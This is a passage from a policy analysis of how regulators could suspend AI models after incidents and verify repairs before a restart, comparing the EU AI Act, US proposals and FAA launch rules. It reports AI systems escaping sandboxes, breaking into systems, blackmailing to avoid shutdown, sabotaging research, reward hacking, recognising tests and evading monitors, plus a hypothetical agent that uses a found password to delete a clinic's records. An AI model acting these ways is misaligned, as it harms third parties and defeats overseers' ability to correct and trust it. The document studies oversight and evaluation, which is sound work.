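### Who can order a stop, and who can lift it

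Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, but does not appear to have ordered the withdrawal of a model yet.

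The Act contains much less detail on letting a model return. The nearest thing to a procedure is a "structured dialogue" that the Commission can open before it makes a demand. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider could presumably negotiate a return in the same way, but the Act doesn't list the evidence the provider would need.

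In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. The review is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten days later the government instead used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer in that position doesn't know what would get a model suspended or restored. State laws offer no alternative, since those enacted in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

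Congress has three main proposals before it. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules for ending a suspension, at least in the version introduced in July. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how they would work:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order. It can restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, and it expires after 45 days.
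2. The developer gets notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. Every order states the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer has met them or the risk has passed.
5. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

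This reverses the arrangement for rockets, where a launch company stays grounded until it satisfies the FAA, however long that takes. Under FRONTIER, the suspension would expire unless the government justified it again, so a developer could wait for it to end. ARI would go further and let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

The events of June are a good argument for time limits, since officials stopped a product used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing their reasons. But the developer holds most of the evidence. While a grounded launch company has every reason to hand over its data, a developer whose suspension will expire in 90 days has less reason to help officials who must prove that the risk remains. One remedy would be to pause the time limit until the developer gives the regulator any required records or access.

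FRONTIER's threshold is also far higher than the launch rules'. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. To suspend the models that attacked Hugging Face, the secretary would have had to argue that they could soon kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the July bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction. Trahan has since produced a revised version, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared it on 4 December with two newer proposals:

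- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and let the commerce secretary block a release.

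Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI outline on 19 November. The secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halts, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model but would not yet have the standards for deciding whether to restore it.

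| Launch step | EU AI Act | US executive action | Proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report** | Compulsory for serious incidents | No general duty | Compulsory for critical safety incidents under FRONTIER |
| **Investigate** | The Commission can evaluate the model itself | No set process | SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies |
| **Stop** | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Export controls, as on 12 June | All three would let the government block dangerous models |
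| **Correct** | The Commission can demand that the provider reduce the risk | No published requirement in June | A FRONTIER order would list the conditions for lifting it |
| **Restart** | No set procedure, though the Commission can accept binding commitments | At the government's discretion | FRONTIER orders would expire or be lifted; MONITOR would require approval before release |
| **Status on 4 December 2026** | In force | In use | None enacted |

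(The FRONTIER entries on reporting, correction and restart follow the July version.)

Two other bills would add narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release. A developer that skipped this step would have seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access. This remedy is clear, but it addresses a missed procedure and would apply even if the model were harmless.

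### One agent, two routes back

A hypothetical case shows how the two launch routes might work for AI. Suppose a developer sells an agent that maintains computer systems for businesses. A customer asks it to free up storage space. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to get into a clinic's server, and deletes the appointment records there. The clinic is not a customer and has never heard of the agent. It recovers most of the records from a backup, and no patient comes to harm.

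The developer suspends the agent for all its customers that day. It leaves the model available as an ordinary chatbot, since the chatbot can't access anyone's files. It preserves the logs, notifies the clinic and reports the incident to a regulator, which for this purpose has powers like the FAA's.

On the first route, the agent stays suspended until the regulator accepts a final report, which in this example takes ten weeks. The developer re-runs the incident and finds that the model treats any password it finds as permission to use it. The developer traces this to training that rewarded finished tasks, and to a release review that dropped a test with stray passwords to meet a deadline. It retrains the model, restores the test and changes who can waive tests. The regulator accepts the report, and the agent returns with all its old powers.

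On the second route, the developer asks to resume after ten days. By then it has a probable cause but no proven repair, so it offers limits that the model can't override, rather than claiming to have changed the model's behaviour. Separate software rejects any password the customer hasn't supplied, confines the agent to a list of machines and blocks deletions. The regulator checks these limits and asks why the existing permission system let the agent through. The developer isn't ready to resume until it can answer that question.

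The return could then happen in stages:

| From | Who can use the agent | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1** | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Day 10** | All existing customers | Read files and suggest changes |
| **Day 24** | 50 volunteer businesses | Make changes that a person has approved one at a time |
| **Day 45** | All existing customers | Make changes it can undo, but delete nothing without approval |
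| **Week 10** | Everyone | Everything it did before, once the regulator has accepted the final report |

The developer would check its logs for new attempts to use a stray password. It would move to the next stage only if it found none, and would go back a stage if it found any. Most customers would get something useful within ten days.

The early stages protect outsiders even if the developer later has to revise its explanation of the cause, as Anthropic did. Removing the agent's ability to delete files serves a similar purpose to closing the airspace before Starship's ninth flight. Requiring a person to approve each change is a weaker protection, because someone who sees hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

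Access to a suspended model can also be restored in stages by customer. Sexton recommends releasing new models first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and a suspended model could return in the same order. If the model was suspended over its hacking ability, the first customers to regain access would be those with the best reason to need it.

Under current American law, nobody outside the company would take part in any of this, because losing one clinic's records falls far below the thresholds in California's law and in FRONTIER. The developer could restart the agent the next morning. In the EU, national authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw an AI product that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so one might step in.

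### What a suspension costs

When the FAA grounds a rocket, satellite owners wait or book another launch, but a business built on an AI model may lose its service within the hour. Anthropic's customers had no warning of the suspension on 12 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could presumably have kept serving Americans.

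Security staff have a particular reason to object to a suspension, because finding flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic said that defenders used the capability at issue every day. Suspending one model takes it away from them, while an attacker can switch to a rival model or to one with published weights. A suspension makes more sense if the model can do something dangerous that the alternatives can't, so a regulator should have to compare them before suspending one. That comparison matters less when a model does harm unprompted. If an agent breaks into strangers' computers, stopping it helps those strangers whatever competing models can do.

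Anthropic also warned that a narrow jailbreak was too low a bar for a recall, and that applying that standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If, as the company believes, no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, then a single jailbreak can't be enough to justify a recall. A workable rule would need thresholds for how much harm a jailbreak makes possible and how easily other people could repeat it.

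Dependence also makes regulators reluctant to switch a model off, even though a hidden fault could do more damage as more hospitals, banks and government offices rely on the model. Developers could make suspension less disruptive by keeping an earlier version ready to take over, and large customers could arrange a second supplier in advance. A regulator could ask to see those arrangements before an incident, as the FAA asks for a mishap plan. Otherwise it may have no real choice but to leave a faulty model running.

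### Suspension and the temptation to stay silent

If reporting an incident automatically led to the model's suspension, a developer would have a strong financial reason not to report an incident that only it knew about.

A developer could have a strong financial incentive to hide an incident if reporting it would lead to a suspension. Suppose the product earns $10 million a day and the suspension would last 30 days, so reporting the incident would cost $300 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone else will find out, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $3 billion to make hiding the incident more expensive than reporting it. FRONTIER's July version sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and reporting rules. For a single violation hidden for a year, the maximum would be $365 million, which is an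 expected penalty of $36.5 million at a 10 per cent chance of discovery.

This leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the honesty of the people involved, all of which favour reporting, but the gap is still too large to close with fines alone. A smaller suspension would reduce it more. If the regulator suspended only one permission, which brought in 5 per cent of the revenue, and restored it after ten days, reporting would cost $5 million and the same fine would be enough.

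Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 fit this reasoning but can't prove it. When the company published details that reflected badly on its models, no rule tied disclosure to suspension, and it did not have to withdraw a product.

The launch rules already separate reporting from grounding to some extent, since an operator can keep flying after reporting a safety problem that falls short of a mishap. An AI regulator could require reports of many kinds of incident but order a suspension only when outsiders were still in danger. The developer in the clinic example would then know before reporting that it would probably lose the agent's power to delete files for a few weeks and keep the rest of its business.

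## Testing whether an AI model has been fixed

After the Falcon 9 failure of 2015, engineers could check that a new strut held its rated load by pulling on it. A retrained AI model has no comparable standard to test against. Its developer can recreate the situation that caused an incident and find that the model now behaves well, but the model may still behave badly when the tools, names or goals change.

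Rocket tests can mislead too. Vibration on Starship's seventh flight was several times stronger than in testing, but once engineers knew that, they could test the next design against stronger vibration. With an AI model, nobody knows all the ways real use may differ from a test.

A regulator would therefore need to be clear about which claim it was approving. The developer might claim that the model no longer tends to do the harmful thing, or only that safeguards would prevent the harm if the model tried. The FAA relies mainly on safeguards, since it accepts that a test rocket may explode. With AI, too, safeguards are usually easier to check than the model's tendencies.

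### Safeguards around the model

| Correction | How an inspector could check it | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Closing an internet connection** | Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox | The model finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox |
| **Software that rejects stray passwords** | Try some stray passwords | The model gets in without a password |
| **A monitor that blocks dangerous actions** | Run it on transcripts of past incidents | The model does something the monitor doesn't recognise |
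| **Clearer instructions** | Read them | The model disregards them |
| **Retraining the model** | Test its behaviour in many situations | It behaves differently in a situation nobody tested |

Retraining is the only correction that changes the model, and an inspector can check most of the others directly. In August, for example, Anthropic asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every hacking evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asked them to have the model try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access, and to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

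Testing a sandbox is fairly similar to pulling on a strut to see whether it holds, except that the load grows with each new model. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. A sandbox that held one model therefore needs to be tested again with the next.

Monitors are harder to check, because many of them are AI models too. Anthropic tested its monitors against the 2026 break-ins, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The filters that block hacking in Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents the company had studied in depth, while those in its programming tool, Claude Code, would have stopped two. But Anthropic already knew about these incidents. In May 2026 it published a harder test, SLEIGHT-Bench, which consists of transcripts that exploit monitors' blind spots.

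Safeguards also protect people only where someone has installed them. A business that connects the same model to its own software may leave them out, and developers switch some of them off for testing. A regulator would therefore often want evidence that the model itself had changed.

### A hypothetical example: 1,000 clean runs

The developer of the hypothetical agent that used an old password to get into a clinic's server might retrain it, give it 1,000 test jobs and see no misuse of a password. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent and smaller if *p* is higher.

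By the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. For 1,000 trials, that is 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 failures in a million similar jobs. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

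A clean result is also weak evidence of a repair if the original fault was rare. If the old agent misused a password in one job out of 10,000, it would pass the same test about 90 per cent of the time without any repair. By contrast, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of Anthropic's re-runs from one point in its incident. An unrepaired model with that failure rate would produce six clean re-runs in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore show with fairly few re-runs that the model has changed at the point where the incident happened. Showing that a fault is rare in ordinary use takes many more runs.

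The 0.3 per cent bound also depends on assumptions that can easily fail:

- The developer may have run ten scenarios 100 times each. If each scenario always turns out the same way, that amounts to only ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26 per cent.
- Real jobs may differ from the test jobs. Suppose one real job in 200 contains a stray password, and the agent misuses half of those passwords. It would fail 2,500 times in a million jobs, but a test without stray passwords would never reveal the fault.
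- The developer may have tried several repairs. If it tests 20 retrained versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.
- The program that grades the runs may miss some failures. If it misses half, the upper bound doubles.

Repeated testing is a practical problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to retrain other models. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent had tested the same model again to try to get a better score.

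### Does a correction work in new situations?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to correct one known fault. In three fictional workplace scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across the three scenarios. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

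| What the model trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | None | 22% |
| **Good behaviour in situations like the test** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics and values** | About 30 million | About 3% |
| **A larger set of the same kind** | About 85 million | About 1% |
| **Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | About 1% |

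The advice examples were quite unlike the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, while in the test the model itself had to act. Yet training on the advice examples achieved the same score as training on the largest set of imitation tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

In a separate, broader automated audit, training on imitation tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. A regulator that saw only the original test would have rated the two corrections equally good.

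Training a model directly on a test also makes that test less useful, because it can improve the score without removing the wider fault. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitation tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with its newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues blame the original fault mainly on safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that models in unfamiliar situations fell back on what they had learned about AI from earlier training, including science fiction. The researchers therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about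 blackmail. The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning, which matters because a developer may keep training a model after correcting it.

In the study, one company tested mostly its own small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some methods worked better than others. They caution that a model that scores zero on their tests could still behave harmfully in other situations.

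Chen and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their AI agents tried to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in models with two to seven billion weights. To score well on a fault, an agent had to improve the model on three to five tests at once. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, training against only one test did not produce a correction that worked more widely.

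In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, close to the finished Opus 4.8's 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. The researchers didn't test whether such gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

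Both studies suggest that broad training can work and that a narrow test is a poor guide. However, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) still judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Later Anthropic case studies include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, problems that a blackmail test wouldn't detect.

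A correction that works on one model may not work on another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models generalised from it to different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. If several of a developer's models share a fault, a regulator would therefore need separate evidence that each has been fixed.

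### When the repair causes damage

Retraining can introduce new faults. While training Mythos Preview in February, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks.

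That fault was visible, but a bad training task can also change how a model behaves far outside that task. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on coding tasks sabotaged safety tools without being taught to.

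Small tests can also miss damage to a model's ordinary abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any correction that clearly harmed performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. But the instruction-following test had only 200 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points before it counted. The ten best corrections all passed, even though scores on that test fell for every one of them, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five.

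Some corrections may also hide a fault from the people looking for it. If a developer rewards a model whenever a monitor doesn't flag it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of behaving better. Anthropic modified its new training monitors to avoid creating that incentive. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to conceal what it was doing.

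### When a model recognises the test

Even a broad test can mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of zero on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them and took the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

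Sonnet 4.5 was also one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of its blackmail test. Training on thousands of imitations might teach a model to recognise tests, but neither account establishes that this happened here.

Test results can still be useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 behaved moderately better when it suspected a test. Upstox reported that Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, partly because the company had also studied the model's internal activity and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

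Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better in a real environment, or they might have made the same claim about it, as Mythos 5 did. Another simulation can't easily settle which is true.

A regulator could ask for tests built from real, recently completed jobs, because a model may have more trouble telling such tests from actual work. The developer could also repeat some tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. If the results changed sharply, the original score would be poor evidence that the model had been fixed.

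### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. It is becoming more important because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

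Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. That work includes investigating incidents and monitoring models' internal activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates this activity into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers. When they used the tool on Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't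 say so.

However, the training does not directly reward true explanations, so a plausible description may still be wrong. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey thinks such tools are promising enough to use in Anthropic's monitors, but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Another approach is to compare a model before and after training. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this after a round of training made a model misbehave. The researchers first looked for the internal features whose activity had changed most. A developer could make the same comparison after a repair to check whether features linked to the fault had become less active, but lower activity would not prove that the fault was gone.

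For now, interpretability is more useful for casting doubt on a claimed repair than for proving that it worked. A regulator has reason to discount a test result if a tool shows that the model recognised the test, but a tool that finds no sign of recognition may have missed it. In Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5, interpretability evidence only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

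### What a developer could submit

Nobody appears to have proposed a full set of evidence for restarting an AI model after an incident. Existing research and the launch rules do suggest most of the parts:

| Evidence | What it would help to show | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| **A cause tested by experiment** | The repair addresses the fault | Launch rules, and the process Kutasov and colleagues describe |
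| **The same tests on the old and new models** | The tests can detect the original fault | Usual practice in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues and Chen and colleagues |
| **Held-out tests, which the repair team has not seen** | The repair works in new situations | Both of those studies |
| **Tests for side effects** | The repair has not caused another fault | Chen and colleagues |
| **A check for test recognition** | The model was not just performing for the test | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, among others |
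| **A record of every attempted repair** | The result was not a lucky one | Suggested by the statistics |
| **Replication by outsiders** | The result does not depend on the developer's choices | Kutasov and colleagues call for replication by other laboratories, but not as a condition for restarting |
| **Staged release** | The repair holds up in real use | Anthropic restarted its training in stages; using customers' jobs to verify a repair is suggested here by analogy |
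| **A trigger for renewed suspension** | Someone will act if the repair fails | Suggested by the launch rules, under which a new mishap can ground a rocket again |

The developer would have to keep the faulty model in working order for the comparison and the replication. The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't have checked a repair to it.

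Several favourable results may also share one weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that safety assessments by AIs doing research could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs was trying to deceive anyone. Their findings would rest on shared assumptions, methods and training, so their errors would tend to be in the same direction. In the audits by Chen and colleagues, for instance, one Claude model both devised the conversations and judged the answers. A regulator should want at least some tests designed and graded independently of the developer's models.

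A staged release provides evidence that laboratory tests can't. Suppose the repaired clinic agent returns first to 50 businesses, which together give it 1,000 jobs a day, and a person must approve every change. If the agent made no attempt to use a stray password in 21 days, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would be about one in 7,000 jobs. This sample is more realistic than a test because the jobs are real, but each business may send the agent similar jobs, and volunteers may be more careful than other customers.

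The approval step also makes the trial safer. If the repair has failed, the person can block the attempt, and the developer learns of the failure without another clinic losing its records. The developer must count blocked attempts as failures of the repair, even though they harmed nobody.

Anthropic's experience shows that a restart needs firm conditions. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems. It required each repaired task to be recertified before use in training. But human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

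The trigger for another suspension would have to depend on the scale of use. During the small trial, the developer could go back a stage after a single attempt. At a million jobs a day, an agent that met a target of one attempt per 10,000 jobs would still make about 100 attempts daily, so a rule that allowed no attempts would keep it suspended indefinitely. The regulator could instead set a maximum rate for blocked attempts and require an immediate suspension if any attempt got past the safeguards.

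## Regulator independence, company candour and public findings

A regulator's approval means little if the regulator isn't free to refuse it or doesn't know what went wrong. The FAA has a legal duty to promote commercial launches as well as regulate them, and it learns about most failures from the company responsible. Outsiders can rarely check its conclusions, because most launch mishap reports aren't published. Government bodies that test AI models have similar weaknesses and less legal power.

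### Promoting launches and regulating them

The federal statute 51 U.S.C. § 50903, as published by FindLaw, requires the transportation secretary to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and reentries. The secretary has delegated this duty to the FAA, along with the power to license launches and investigate mishaps. Vogell and colleagues reported that the Air Line Pilots Association called this combination "a direct conflict of interest" in an October 2025 letter to the FAA.

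The FAA's duties to protect the public and promote the launch industry are usually compatible, since an industry that killed bystanders would not grow for long. They conflict when a company wants to fly again before the cause of its last rocket failure is known. The FAA began allowing this in 2020, after companies asked about it. GAO found that the agency encouraged companies to use this faster route and explained it to those that hadn't heard of it. An agency concerned only with safety would have less reason to promote the route, though GAO's finding doesn't show that any particular clearance was unsafe.

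Congress has separated the promotion of an industry from its regulation before. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, it ended the FAA's mandate to promote air travel and made safety the agency's highest priority, but it kept the agency's duty to promote space launches.

An executive order of August 2025, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025), put more weight on promoting the industry. It made it federal policy to increase the number of launches substantially by 2030. President Trump told the transportation secretary to "eliminate or expedite" environmental reviews and other obstacles to licences, and to consider which safety requirements to drop for rockets that carry a flight termination system. By October 2026 the department had proposed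 five rule changes to streamline licensing, according to SatNews' *DOT Proposes Five FAA Rule Changes* (2026).

The order also created a post to advise the secretary on deregulation, and directed the FAA to put a "noncareer" executive, meaning a political appointee, in charge of its launch office. An administration can dismiss a political appointee far more easily than a career official, so an appointee who grounds an important rocket takes a greater personal risk.

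The government also needs the rockets it regulates. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, was also NASA's acting head for part of 2025. That October he complained on television that SpaceX was "behind" on the version of Starship it was building as NASA's lunar lander. So the official ultimately responsible for whether Starship was safe to fly was also pressing SpaceX to hurry.

### Inspectors and workload

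As launches became more frequent, the FAA cut its inspection teams for lower-risk launches from seven people to three, some of whom did two jobs. It kept the larger teams for flights with people on board. Sending fewer inspectors to a proven rocket is sensible, but FAA officials told GAO they needed more staff overall.

*FAA Seeks Input on New Spaceports, Launch Airspace Corridors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the FAA now expects launches and reentries to reach 10,000 a year over the next decade. If even 1 per cent of them ended in a mishap, the agency would have 100 investigations a year to oversee, twice the number of mishaps GAO counted over 23 years. The government has announced a hiring push, but *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* (U.S. Department of Transportation) states that its purpose is to streamline licensing.

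In early 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency cut jobs across the federal government. FAA staff were therefore judging SpaceX while its chief executive helped decide how many federal employees kept their jobs. In May the FAA approved SpaceX's request to launch Starship from Texas up to 25 times a year instead of five. Vogell and colleagues did not report any evidence that Musk's position influenced the approval.

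### The suspended debris review

In February 2025, after debris from Starship's seventh flight fell across Caribbean air routes, FAA leaders convened an expert panel on the danger that failed launches pose to aircraft. By May the panel had identified several high risks, including aircraft declaring emergencies or diverting suddenly and controllers becoming overloaded, according to a Wall Street Journal article from that December, which To Vima republished.

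FAA records showed that in January three aircraft, carrying about 450 people in total, had to choose between crossing the closed zone and running low on fuel. A controller also had to intervene to stop two aircraft from colliding.

The FAA suspended the review in August, before the panel had finished. It said that most of the panel's recommendations were already being put into effect and that it needed to consult more experts, including some from other countries. According to an internal email, the agency would handle debris risk at a different policymaking level.

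The first part of that explanation has some support, since the FAA had enlarged its debris zones before Flight 8 and closed airspace in advance for Flight 9. But other hazards may remain after an agency acts on early recommendations, and the FAA could consult more experts without stopping the work of those it already had. FAA policies call for such reviews. Current and former officials told the Journal that the agency would be troubled if an airline or manufacturer halted its own review before fixing the problems.

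Five months after suspending the panel that was studying the danger, the FAA warned airlines that launches could "significantly reduce safety". According to ProPublica, the FAA had issued about 245 such alerts on various subjects in two decades, and this was the first about launches and reentries. The alert cautioned that debris could also fall where the agency does not activate no-fly zones, such as international airspace without radar coverage.

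### Government evaluators and AI developers

American AI policy also gives one body jobs that may conflict. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It asked the centre to test models for security risks, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The centre may find it awkward to publish a result that foreign regulators could use against an American developer.

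Government contracts with AI companies also make it harder for a regulator to act independently. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the armed forces come to depend on a model, officials who want to suspend it will have to argue with another part of their own government. The FAA has a similar problem with Starship, because grounding it would delay NASA's lunar lander.

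Expertise may be the easier problem to solve. The FAA can't employ a specialist in every rocket, so it relies on experts in particular functions, such as propulsion, who question the company's engineers. An AI regulator could hire specialists in sandboxes, monitoring and training. They could ask why nobody had checked an internet connection without knowing everything about the model. But they would need a large computing budget, as did the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face break-in.

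Access is harder to secure without a law. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can find and publish faults in leading models. But a developer that provides a model voluntarily can offer less access next time, so an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The FAA faces less of this pressure because launch companies must open their records to keep their licences.

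An independent regulator would also protect developers. The government never explained why it suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had applied a consistent standard or singled out one company. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing frontier models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

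Launch regulation is more open than the American AI framework. The FAA withholds much of the evidence about individual mishaps, but it publishes its casualty limits and the factors it considers before a return to flight. Outsiders can at least argue about whether that standard is right, whereas under the AI framework they have neither the standard nor the evidence.

### The Cruise crash

FAA officials say they have never seen a launch company wilfully hide a violation, but the history of driverless cars shows that a company can mislead its regulators without hiding that an accident happened.

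On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired. Staff played, or tried to play, a full video of the crash in several meetings, but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. The company had decided to rely on the video alone, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only later, from another government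 agency.

| Who examined Cruise's conduct | Conclusion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **California Department of Motor Vehicles** | The cars were unsafe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| **Quinn Emanuel, for Cruise** | Poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof of an intention to deceive | Cruise accepted the findings |
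| **California Public Utilities Commission** | Cruise had given it incomplete information | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| **National Highway Traffic Safety Administration** | Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting, September 2024 |
| **Federal prosecutors** | Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

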